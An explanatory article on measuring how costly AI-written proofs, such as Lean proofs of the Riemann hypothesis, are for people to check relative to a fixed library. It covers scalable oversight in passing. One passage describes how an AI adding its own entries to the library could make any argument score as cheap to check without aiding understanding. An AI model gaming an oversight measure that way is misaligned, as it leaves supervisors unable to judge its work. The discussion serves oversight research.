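# Library-relative cost measures for judging whether people can check an AI's output

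## Why an argument can be correct and still be too costly for people to check

Library-relative cost measures estimate how much work a person must do to check an argument, given the concepts and results that the person already knows. They are needed because AI systems produce correct arguments that are too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to read. In a prominent case, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the count of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 files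 and about 17 million lines.

Five days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a second proof of the same theorems, written with colleagues and Claude. At about 76,000 lines, it is about 220 times shorter than the first. Computers have fully checked both proofs, and both are correct. Reading either one would still be a very large job for a person, and the shorter one may not take 220 times less work.

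### Proofs that a machine can check

A theorem is a statement that has a proof, and a proof is a chain of steps that leads to the statement from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A lemma is a result that someone proves in order to use it in the proof of another. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write proofs as code and which checks every step. Three lines of Lean are enough to show all of this:

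```
import Mathlib
lemma twice_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
theorem fourteen_even : Even (7 + 7) := twice_even 7
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, which people have largely written and reviewed. Mathlib defines a number as `Even` if it equals r + r for some r. The next line is a lemma that n + n is even for every natural number n. Its statement comes before `:=` and its proof comes after. The proof uses n as r, then uses `rfl` to show that the two sides are the same expression. The last line is the theorem that 7 + 7 is even, and its whole proof cites the lemma with 7 in place of n.

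Lean turns each such proof into a fully explicit form and passes it to the kernel, the small trusted part of the program that checks it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, because a bug in one will probably be absent from the others. After AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, Breitner wrote another checker, con-leche, which has a formal proof of its own correctness. Anyone who trusts these programs can skip everything after `:=`, which saves reading a few symbols in the example and millions of lines in Alpöge's proof.

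### Three questions about one proof

Asking whether a proof "checks out" combines three questions: whether each step follows from what came before, whether the formal statement means what people wanted to know, and whether a person can follow the argument and judge it. These questions have different answers and take very different amounts of work to answer.

Computers checked the validity of the steps in about a day. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, replayed them through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda, an independent checker, on the 1,484,729 declarations (named definitions and results) on which the main theorems depend. These checks found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a nanoda run over the full exported proof that took under 28 minutes. Such checking can require powerful hardware. In *…and the proof is checked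 in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But people can buy or borrow hardware, and the checking requires almost no work from a human reader.

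Statement fidelity, the match between the formal statement and the informal question, took little work to establish here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. For other theorems, establishing it can take a lot of work. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after the release. In it, volunteers reported that two separate tools had compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical. The joint statement certifies the proof as correct and ends by looking forward to the work that "will help explain the new ideas in this proof."

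*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) states that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. People have to produce that explanation, or at least receive it. Torres also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao puts the result at the far end of a range that runs from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Rubinstein, a specialist, has begun a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI models. Its second version, dated two days after the release, runs to 265 pages and treats only Riemann's original case. It bases the result on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The central inequality was still missing from that version, although the machines had already finished their work.

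The problem predates this proof and can occur in proofs much shorter than millions of lines. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written proofs of several thousand lines that Lean accepts but people struggle to understand, and treats simplification as a research problem for that reason.

A proof can also be readable without being correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Within hours, Torres writes, readers working with AI models had reported problems in it. They could look for faults because the draft gave them claims to test, whereas readers could do little with the 17 million lines except run the checkers.

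### What the line counts measure

Volunteers first tried to shrink Alpöge's proof by deleting what it did not need. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) gives the original as 17,507,967 lines and the trimmed version as 13,737,791, a cut of about a fifth. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a narrower attempt that used automatic tools to remove only the code that the final theorems never cite. That removed about 8%, and the resulting version did not compile. The proof as it stood therefore used most of its text, even though the theorem did not require it.

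Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead of pruning it. According to a brief account by Sernau that Jay reproduces, the team replaced defined names with their definitions until it had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications there, and then reorganized the result into definitions. Flattening brings together steps from different files, so a simplification can span several files. Some parts needed a different argument. The original used material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory, and the new version does not. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation under human direction. Rubinstein checked the result on November 26 and found that the theorem statements were identical to the original ones and that six kernels accepted the proofs.

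The figure of 220 compares two counts that include different things. The 76,000 lines are code only. Comments bring the total to about 95,000, and blank lines to about 113,000. Dehaye's figure for the original appears to count every line, and on that basis the new text is about 155 times shorter. Sernau's own comparison starts from about 15 million lines, which gives a factor of about 200. The choice among these ratios matters little, but a ratio that changes by about a third depending on whether comments and blank lines are counted is a poor guide to human effort.

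The two editions released by Sernau's team show a worse problem with counting lines. The compact edition aims at the fewest lines. The longer edition, meant for people to read, has about 300,000 lines of code, or 478,000 lines in all, with a clearer structure and a good deal of explanatory text. The team evidently thought that readers would be better off with four times as much code. If the team is right, a score that counted lines would rank the two editions in the wrong order.

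No one knows how short the proof could become. Jay quotes a developer who was using a rival AI model on a $100 subscription and had covered about 70% of the argument in 35,000 lines when Anthropic's version appeared. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines. Dehaye found that the readable edition had stayed at about 480,000 lines through more than 2,000 further accepted changes, and took this as a sign that small edits had stopped helping and that any real gain would need a larger change. A text's final length seems to depend a good deal on who shortens it and how.

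Authors can just as easily make a proof longer without changing the theorem. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later called that figure a joke, said he had stretched the text on purpose, and bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary; the real length was about 60,000 pages. Raw length is therefore a property of a text, and one theorem can have proofs of many lengths. The length of the shortest possible proof from a given starting point would be a property of the theorem, but for the Riemann hypothesis, 76,000 lines is only an upper limit on that length.

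How hard an argument is to check depends as much on what the reader already knows as on how it is written. Jay reports an analysis by the volunteers in which the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. If Mathlib had contained all of those theories, the same argument would have taken about 1.2 million lines. A specialist who knows them faces an amount of work closer to that figure. A student who has never met them faces more work than even the full original suggests, because code that builds a theory does not teach it.

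### Measuring the cost against a library

Mathematicians can wait for an explanation of a theorem once a proof kernel has verified it, but people who supervise AI systems are often in a worse position. Developers train and monitor their models partly on judgments of what the models produce, and those judgments are of little use if the judge cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, for example by having a second AI criticise the first or having two AIs debate. Whatever the method, a person with limited time eventually has to assess some argument. For a security review or a research plan, there is usually no kernel to check the steps, so the person has to judge whether the steps are valid as well as what their point is. It would be useful to know in advance which arguments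 such a person can check in the time available.

The proposal is to measure that cost relative to a library, the definitions and results that the intended readers are assumed to know and trust. For a given reader and library L, C(x given L) is the cost of checking an output x when the reader can use anything in L at a small fixed cost. In the three lines of Lean, the cost depends on the choice of L. Suppose each citation or elementary step costs one unit. If L contains both `Even` and `twice_even`, checking the theorem that 7 + 7 is even costs one unit, for the citation. If L contains only `Even`, the reader must also check the lemma, and the cost is two. A reader who doesn't know the definition of an even number has to learn it first, and it is less clear how to measure the cost of that.

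If L contained the theorem itself, the cost in this example would be one unit however hard the theorem was. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe Alpöge's release as "a Lean library", and in the programmer's sense it is one, because other code can load it and cite the Riemann hypothesis in a single line. An AI that could add its own work to L could cut almost any cost to nearly nothing without helping readers understand any more than before. The natural precaution is to use a frozen library, one fixed before the AI produces its output.

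The general form doesn't specify what C should count, but there are three main candidates. Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write x in a language that already has names for the items in L. Proof size with reuse is the number of steps in an argument, except that it counts the proof of a repeated piece only once and adds a small amount each time the argument uses that piece again. Explanation cost is the effort of teaching a reader the concepts they lack and then checking the argument. A text and a library are enough to compute description length and proof size, at least for the version in hand. Explanation cost is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but it depends on facts about the reader that aren't in the text.

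Most of the evidence on these measures comes from formal mathematics, because there the library and the proof are both specified exactly. A given version of Mathlib is a fixed list of definitions and results, and a Lean proof records every item it uses. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, could therefore compile 96 projects from OpenAI's AI-written mathematics and two human research projects against the same version of Mathlib, and compare the proofs step by step. Nobody can yet do that with a legal opinion or a plan for an experiment, where much of what the argument relies on is never written down.

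## Which library, and whose knowledge it stands for

A library-relative cost has a definite value only once the library is fixed. An exact description of a library L must list its entries, give a version or date, and state how much using an entry adds to the cost. Each entry is a definition, a proved result or an automatic tool, and has a name that arguments can cite. If the list includes a result, it must also include every definition in the result's statement, because a reader who doesn't know what a prime is can't use a theorem about primes. It doesn't need to include the result's proof, since readers trust the entry and won't recheck it. Tools need entries because they replace steps. Lean's `omega` command, for example, settles many statements about whole-number arithmetic on its own. A reader can count a call to `omega` as one step if they trust it, but otherwise has to check everything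 it generates.

A theorem in the library has a cost of only one citation, so anyone measuring the cost of an argument for it has to remove it first. Removing the theorem alone may not be enough, because other statements in the library may depend on it. For example, one short proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ..., taken over all the primes, grows without limit, which could not happen if there were finitely many primes. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) found that Mathlib's proof of this fact depends, through a chain of technical lemmas, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. If the fact stayed in the library, the short proof would have a low measured cost and would appear to be independent of the theorem. To find such cases, Nikolaou had to list by hand the Mathlib statements that trivially imply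 each theorem.

### Four candidate libraries

Mathlib is the easiest candidate to specify. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured a version with about 2.4 million lines and 254,173 declarations, far more than any one person could know. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes a team of about 30 maintainers and a compulsory review of every change, which also teaches newcomers how to design definitions well. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark that uses past review outcomes, distinguishes contributions that Lean accepts from those that are ready to merge. An entry in Mathlib is therefore evidence that some expert found it useful and sensibly stated, as well as correct.

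Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, notes that Mathlib lacks the definitions and theorems for much research-level mathematics, and that strict human review keeps its growth linear. Mathlib also lacks many small, familiar facts that specialists use without comment. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, used AI to generate such lemmas and obtained 1,506 proofs that Lean accepted. They cleaned up six lemmas by hand and submitted them to Mathlib. Reviewers merged three and rejected one as redundant, and the team did not pursue the other two. A fact's absence from Mathlib is therefore weak evidence that a reader doesn't know it.

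A textbook curriculum is smaller, and its entries come in an order that students can follow. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, used Euclid's *Elements* as such a library. They had three AI models prove all 465 propositions, in five runs, and let each proof cite only definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. They compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. To score two proofs, they divided the number of items both cite by the number that at least one cites. The score averaged about 0.68 between runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and about 0.37 between that model's proofs and the human ones.

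The AI proofs differed from the human ones mostly in citing more foundational items, such as definitions and postulates, which made up about 40% of the AI citations and 13% of the human ones. The models had the same library as the human author, but they tended to build up from these items where the human proof cites a later theorem. At one unit per citation, the Opus proofs would total nearly twice as many units as the human proofs, and those by the two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, about 2.6 times as many. Part of that gap comes from how many steps are written down. For about 68% of the propositions, the Opus proofs followed the human path at a different level of detail, for instance by citing a common notion that Heath's text leaves unstated. A textbook leaves out steps that its readers can supply for themselves, so counting citations penalises an author who writes them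 down.

The literature of a specialist community is closer to the knowledge an expert reader brings to an argument. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoIP, a Lean library for inverse problems, the mathematics of working back from indirect measurements to their cause. AI agents write the Lean code. The mathematicians write the informal statements and check that the formal ones match, without reading the proofs. AutoIP cites Mathlib for results that Mathlib already has, so it also shows how much general mathematics this part of the field uses. Of its 73 theorems and 51 definitions, 22 theorems and 14 definitions come from Mathlib. By November 2026 AI agents had checked all the statements against their informal versions, but the mathematicians had reviewed only 25 of the theorems themselves, so it is too early to assume that the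 community knows and trusts the whole library.

A community can also trust a result and misapply it. One theorem in a standard 1996 textbook, which Clason's lecture notes repeat, gives a condition under which a method for solving inverse problems converges to the right answer as the noise in the data shrinks. The theorem is true, but its condition is much stricter than it looks, because it forces the method to return zero on all data no larger than the noise. A linear method whose settings depend only on the noise level must then return zero on all data, so it can converge only in the trivial case where the right answer is always zero. The lecture notes nevertheless apply the theorem to methods of this kind, so those proofs fail, although the conclusions are correct.

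Clason and colleagues discovered this when they required a nontrivial example that meets the conditions of each theorem in AutoIP. This theorem was the only one for which the agents had just the trivial example. If a library took the literature as it stands, an author could cite the theorem for one unit in arguments where it doesn't apply.

The remaining candidate is the knowledge of one reader, since that person's checking time depends on it. Nobody has a list of this knowledge. It grows as the person reads, so it can't stay fixed for long, and scores for two readers would not be comparable. It also includes things that no list of results records, such as a feel for standard tricks and a memory of how similar proofs went. A fixed version of Mathlib is therefore the practical choice for measurement, as long as people read the score as describing an imaginary reader who has all of Mathlib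 at hand and knows nothing else. Checking could take a real reader more or less effort.

### Looking up a name and knowing a concept

The imaginary reader can look up any entry with a small, fixed amount of effort, but looking up an entry is different from knowing it. Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI agents write and review under guidelines from people, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. Anyone can open it and find a definition. Freezing the library would stop an AI from adding entries to suit its next proof, but it wouldn't help people know more of what the library contains.

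Even a familiar name can mislead. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, including inputs for which they make no sense. Mathlib's `finrank` gives the dimension of a vector space as a natural number, and it returns 0 when the dimension is infinite. Clason and colleagues describe an AI agent that used `finrank` to formalise a simple lemma about two subspaces, U and V, of a Hilbert space (a space with a notion of length and angle, possibly of infinite dimension). If U has finite dimension and V has a larger one, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to U. When V is infinite-dimensional, the formal condition requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is impossible. The formal lemma therefore doesn't cover the infinite-dimensional case, although the informal lemma does.

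Mathlib's documentation explains this convention, but a reader who already knows what "dimension" means has little reason to look it up, and would probably read the formal lemma as the informal one. The AutoIP team now compares dimensions in a way that handles infinite ones correctly. A cost measure that assigns a fixed value to each citation suits a reader who knows both the concept and the library's version of it. Someone who knows only the concept either has to do more work or makes a mistake without noticing.

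### Familiarity in bits per token

It is hard to find out which concepts a reader knows, but much easier to measure how closely a text resembles the texts in a library. Aryal did this for Lean code with a five-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each token (a symbol or a piece of a name) from the four before it. If the model gives the next token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/128 takes seven. A low average per token means the code closely resembles the model's training text, in this case Mathlib.

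How the text is prepared affects the result. Aryal's program removed comments and split names into the parts Mathlib builds them from, so that `Nat.le_succ_of_le` became `Nat`, `le`, `succ`, `of` and `le`. A new name made of familiar parts then adds little to the score, while an unknown part adds more because the model has to spell it out letter by letter. To avoid making Mathlib look artificially familiar, Aryal divided it into five parts and scored each with a model trained on the other four.

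Mathlib scored 5.15 bits per token, human research code written to prove particular theorems scored 6.67, and OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics scored 7.00. The model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 36, 102 and 128 equally likely tokens, respectively. A random sample of OpenAI's text scored higher than a random sample of Mathlib's 94% of the time. But the human research code scored much closer to OpenAI's library than to Mathlib. The parts of it intended for Mathlib scored 5.15 bits, the same as Mathlib, although they came from only two projects. The score seems to depend more on whether authors follow Mathlib's conventions than on whether they are human.

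Names account for 76% of the 1.83-bit gap between OpenAI's text and Mathlib's, and syntax accounts for only 0.28 bits. An author could therefore lower the score a good deal by choosing more conventional names, without changing any step of a proof. Better names help readers, but they don't shorten the argument.

Asher and Pellegrino tried a similar measure on six other libraries, with a model that predicts each token from the two before it. Their results don't separate human from AI authors at all. Mathlib's own subject areas cost between 7.1 and 8.7 bits per token. Three of the four AI-written libraries fell within that range, at 7.9, 8.1 and 8.3, and the fourth cost 9.4. The two libraries that people review, for computer science and physics, both fell outside it, at 9.8 and 8.8. Asher and Pellegrino concluded that the measure mainly reflects vocabulary and left it out of their main analysis.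 (Their figures are not on the same scale as Aryal's, because the models and the preparation differ.)

### What else a comparison with Mathlib picks up

According to Aryal, Mathlib's house style, purpose, version, tools and subject matter could each make AI-written proofs look different for reasons unrelated to AI. These properties would affect any measure that uses Mathlib as its library.

House style alone can change the measured distance between libraries. Aryal also compared which kinds of proof step each collection uses and how often. On this measure, OpenAI's proofs were 316 bits from Mathlib's. But Mathlib had recently switched from `omega` to a newer command that does the same job, `lia`, and OpenAI's library still used `omega`. When Aryal counted the two commands as the same step, the distance fell to 280 bits. About a tenth of the original distance therefore came from a change Mathlib's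 maintainers had made to their own code.

Mathlib also has a different purpose from most of the code it is compared with. Its contributors state lemmas in general form so that others can use them, while research projects aim at one result and may contain unfinished parts. In Aryal's data, typical human research projects leave 14% of hypotheses unused, compared with 12% for OpenAI's code and 8% for Mathlib. This suggests that unused hypotheses are common in research code in general, though the human sample has only 11 compiled projects from two efforts. Asher and Pellegrino found further evidence in Archive and Counterexamples, two collections that Mathlib's community maintains outside the main library. These one-off proofs, which people write and review, resemble the AI-written libraries in proof structure but differ in other ways. For example, only 3.3% of their declarations are private,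 meaning that other files can't use them, against 14% to 37% in the AI-written libraries.

The library version matters because proofs can stop working when the library changes. Aryal compiled everything against one version of Mathlib and lost 20% of the theorems in an AI-written project on sphere packing, 67% of those in a set of AI solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and 222 of the 4,898 in a human-written project on a theorem of Carleson. Longer proofs break more often, so the surviving ones make a collection look simpler than it was. Anyone who freezes the library for a comparison should therefore use the version the author worked with, or report what was lost.

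Tools have an even larger effect. When `omega` settles a claim, it writes a detailed justification, called a certificate, into the proof that the kernel checks. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% of those in Mathlib's. When Aryal counted each certificate as one step, the distance between the two collections fell from 280 bits to 182, compared with 49 bits between random samples of Mathlib and the rest of it. Whether to count certificates in full depends on whether the intended reader trusts the tool, so tools need their own entries in a library.

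Differences in subject matter are easier to control for, at least in the text comparison. OpenAI's library and Mathlib share 17 areas with at least three projects each. In all 17, the typical OpenAI project took more bits per token than the typical Mathlib project, and being in OpenAI's library added about 1.5 bits on average. The comparison of proof steps did not control for subject matter. Aryal responds to all five problems by comparing a proof with other versions of itself, for instance with and without its inline claims, which removes the need for a reference collection.

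### Measuring how far apart two proofs are

A reader may know a different proof of the same theorem, and it would be useful to know how much that helps. Nikolaou defined 19 measures of the distance between two proofs and tested them on five proofs that the primes never run out:

- Euclid's proof supposes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies the list together and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be on the list, so it divides both the product and the product plus 1, which is impossible.
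- A rearranged version proves the core of Euclid's argument as a lemma and then derives the theorem from it.
- A finer version spells out one of Euclid's steps in more detail.
- Goldbach's proof uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on. No two of them share a prime factor, so a list of k primes can't supply factors for k + 1 of them.
- Furstenberg's proof treats certain sets of integers as "open", in the sense of topology. If the list of primes were finite, the set containing only 1 and −1 would be open, but every nonempty open set in this topology is infinite.

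Nikolaou labelled the rearranged and finer versions of Euclid's proof "same" as the original, Goldbach's proof "similar" and Furstenberg's "dissimilar". He wrote all five proofs in his own small proof checker, using a shared set of 20 lemmas.

The measures belong to six families. Syntactic measures compare the written form of the proofs, and structural measures compare how conclusions connect to hypotheses and lemmas. Dependency and resource measures compare the results, subject areas and axioms that the proofs use. Semantic measures compare what the proofs compute, and information-theoretic measures compare how well the proofs compress. Higher-categorical measures count the simplification steps that connect two proofs, or identify the level of abstraction at which they become the same. The table gives some of the similarities Nikolaou found between Euclid's proof and others, where 1 means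 identical.

| Measure | Rearranged | Finer | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance on the proofs as written | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Edit distance after removing detours | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Overlap of dependencies | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Missing prime that the proof produces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Compression of the informal text | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

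Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one proof's tree of steps into another's. It fails because moving an argument into a lemma changes as much of the tree as replacing the argument. Removing detours, such as a lemma used only once, makes Euclid's proof and its rearranged version identical. But it still places Furstenberg's topological proof closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's.

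The overlap of dependencies does better because it ignores how the author arranged the proof. It counts everything that each proof uses, directly or indirectly, and divides the number of items that two proofs share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Euclid's proof has 13 dependencies and Goldbach's has 17. They share 9 of 21 distinct items, which gives an overlap of 0.43. Furstenberg's proof has 23 dependencies and shares 9 of 27 with Euclid's, which gives 0.33. Nikolaou suggests that this measure matches intuition because mathematicians judge similarity largely by the concepts that an argument uses.

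Semantic measures show a surprising match between Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's. Each proof shows that any finite list of primes misses one, so running the proof on a list produces a missing prime. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, Euclid's proof multiplies the numbers and adds 1 to get 211, which is prime. Goldbach's gives 17. Furstenberg's also gives 211, and it agreed with Euclid's on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried. In Furstenberg's proof, if the set {1, −1} were open, it would have to contain a whole arithmetic progression through 1, with the product of the primes as its step. The next term after 1 is the product plus 1, which is Euclid's number.

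This agreement depends on the program taking the next term. If it takes the one after that, the two proofs disagree on every list. Either way, a reader who knows Euclid's proof still has to learn some topology before checking Furstenberg's, so what a proof computes is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The overlap of dependencies is a better guide because it shows which concepts the reader might lack, though it doesn't show how long the argument is.

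### Ten properties, and a test in Lean

Nikolaou also asked whether each measure has ten properties that a good measure of distance should have:

1. Reflexivity: every proof has distance zero from itself.
2. Symmetry: the distance is the same in both directions.
3. Triangle inequality: a detour through a third proof is never shorter than the direct distance.
4. Invariance under renaming: changing the names of variables makes no difference.
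5. Invariance under rearrangement: moving part of an argument into a lemma makes almost no difference.
6. Robustness to detail: a more detailed version stays closer to the original than any different proof does.
7. Discrimination: different arguments have clearly different positions.
8. Intuitive order: the "same" proof comes closest, then the "similar" one, then the "dissimilar" one.
9. Computability: a program can find the distance for realistic proofs in reasonable time.
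10. Use on informal proofs: the measure also works on proofs as mathematicians write them.

Nikolaou tested the first eight properties with a program and judged the last two himself. He argues that the properties also indicate whether an AI could safely be trained to optimise a measure. No measure has all ten. The overlap of dependencies scored 9.5, losing half a point because someone has to extract the cited results from an informal proof by hand. Edit distance on the proofs as written scored 6.

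He then repeated the study in Lean with 18 measures and 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of the primes, the irrationality of the square root of 2, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. Dependency overlap again did well, scoring 9. It gave average similarities to the starting proof of 1.00 for "same" proofs, 0.66 for "similar" ones and 0.45 for "dissimilar" ones. Edit distance sometimes did even worse than before. For example, two versions of one argument about the square root of 2 had a similarity of only 0.04, because Lean had put the output of an automatic tool directly into one proof and into separate lemmas for the other.

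Some errors don't show in the averages. For the theorem about primes, the overlap with Euclid's proof was 0.88 for Goldbach's proof, 0.71 for a finer version of Euclid's own argument, and 0.70 for Furstenberg's proof. A proof that just cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem scored 0.66, below Furstenberg's, although the argument behind the citation is nearly the same as Euclid's. For someone who trusts Mathlib, this proof would be the easiest to check. Distance from a known proof and library-relative cost can therefore move in opposite directions.

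Symmetry is also a questionable requirement for a measure of cost, because knowing one proof may help with a second more than the second helps with the first. Nikolaou has a separate estimate for this. If C(A) is the length of proof A after compression by an ordinary file compressor, and AB is A followed by B, the estimate is

(C(AB) − C(A)) / C(B).

This is the extra space B takes up once A is available, as a share of the space B takes up alone. A value near 0 means that A contains almost everything needed to write B, and a value near 1 means that A hardly helps. With detours removed, Furstenberg's proof given Euclid's came out at 0.65, and Euclid's given Furstenberg's at 0.47. The rearranged version of Euclid's proof helps most. The original given that version scored only 0.07, as did that version given the original. The original given the finer version scored 0.10, and the finer version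 given the original scored 0.27. These figures are rough, since the texts are short and a file compressor detects only repeated strings of characters. But they have the form a library-relative measure needs, with A as what the reader already has and B as the new argument.

The labels "same", "similar" and "dissimilar" are Nikolaou's own, so his results show how well each measure agrees with one person's judgement of a few classical proofs. As of November 2026, he had prepared a survey in which mathematicians would rate all 51 pairs of Lean proofs of the same theorem on a scale from 1 to 7, but he had not collected any ratings. The survey asks how different two proofs are, and would not measure how long someone who knows one proof takes to check the other.

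## Description length relative to a library

Nikolaou's estimate of how much one proof helps with another uses a file compressor as a rough substitute for a quantity that nobody can compute exactly. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed to measure the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, give the definitions. If A is a programming language whose programs are strings of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of a text x in A is

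K_A(x) = the length of the shortest A-program that prints x.

A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The conditional form, K_A(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a library L, K_A(x given L) is the number of bits that someone who already has L still needs to reproduce x.

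No program can compute K for every text, as Bédard (2025) shows in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If one could, a program much shorter than a million bits could use it to find and print a text whose K is above a million bits, which is a contradiction. But the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x). The length of a compressed file, or of a version of x written with a library's names, also gives an upper limit once the fixed length of the program that unpacks it is added.

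### A constant as large as the library

K depends on the choice of language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. There is a universal language U such that, for every other language A, some constant c satisfies K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c for all texts x. The proof starts by numbering all the programming languages. U counts the zeros at the start of its input, skips the 1 that follows them, and runs the rest as a program in the language with that number. If A is language number e, putting e zeros and a 1 in front of any A-program turns it into a U-program, so c = e + 1.

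In practice the constant is the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. Kolmogorov expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is little compared with the length of his example, the text of *War and Peace*.

The constant is much larger when one of the languages has a library built in. An interpreter for a language that includes all of Mathlib has to contain Mathlib, so it is many millions of bits long. A hundred-line argument is far shorter than that, so the theorem gives no useful information about it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the same point about short sequences in general, noting that for any given sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by changing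 an ordinary universal language so that a very short program prints the chosen text. An author who can choose the language can therefore make any text look simple, and freezing the library removes that choice.

A larger library also makes each citation longer, though only slightly. If all N entries are equally likely, a name takes log₂ N bits, or about 18 bits for Mathlib, so doubling the library adds one bit to each name. A good code gives shorter names to entries that authors cite often. In Bédard's example of a race between eight horses with unequal chances, such a code reports the winner in 2 bits on average, whereas names of equal length take 3. A name in a library of a million equally likely entries is only twice as long as one in a library of a thousand, but no reader could learn a thousand times as many results with twice the effort.

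### Charging for new definitions

Even with a frozen library, an AI can define new terms inside its own output, and a fair score has to charge for them. A two-part code does this by adding the length of the new definitions to the length of the argument that uses them:

cost of x given L = (length of D, written with L) + (length of x, written with L and D),

where D is the set of new definitions that makes the sum smallest.

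Two other lengths help show the effect of using names. An item's wrapped length is the number of symbols in it as written, using the library's names. Its unwrapped length is the number of symbols in it after replacing names with their definitions until only primitive symbols remain.

For example, suppose the only primitive symbol is 1, numbers are sums of symbols, and plus signs don't count toward length. The unwrapped length of 27 is 27 symbols. If the library has names for 3, 9, 27 and all higher powers of 3, the wrapped length of 27 is one symbol. The number 25 is smaller but takes five symbols, because the shortest way to write it is 9 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 1.

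If the library has no names, the author must define them, and the definitions count toward the length. Defining 3 as 1 + 1 + 1 takes four symbols, three for the sum and one for the new name. Defining 9 as 3 + 3 + 3 takes another four. With these two names, 25 takes 8 + 5 = 13 symbols, and 27, written as 9 + 9 + 9, takes 8 + 3 = 11. A name for 27 would add four symbols and save only two. The description of 25 is therefore less than a fifth longer than that of 27, whereas it is five times as long when the library supplies the names.

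If a text uses a piece of m symbols k times, naming the piece saves k(m − 1) symbols but adds m + 1. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, write that a new symbol is already useful for compression if it is used more than once. By this count, two uses shorten the text only if the piece has at least four symbols. Naming a three-symbol piece leaves the length unchanged at two uses and shortens the text from the third.

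*Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) applies this kind of compression to Metamath, another library of computer-checked proofs. A program finds recurring patterns in the proofs, turns them into new lemmas and rewrites the proofs to use them. Part of the saving came from many lemmas that few proofs use, but in each of 18 topics the program also found heavily used lemmas that may be worth adding to Metamath. Both kinds shorten a two-part code, but a reader gains little from learning a lemma that only two proofs cite.

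### Why a few names go a long way

In the counting example, a few names let a short text express much more. The table shows how far one can count under a given limit on the symbols used to write each number.

| Symbols allowed | Every number up to | Named powers of 3 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 7 | 79 | 3 |
| 9 | 241 | 4 |

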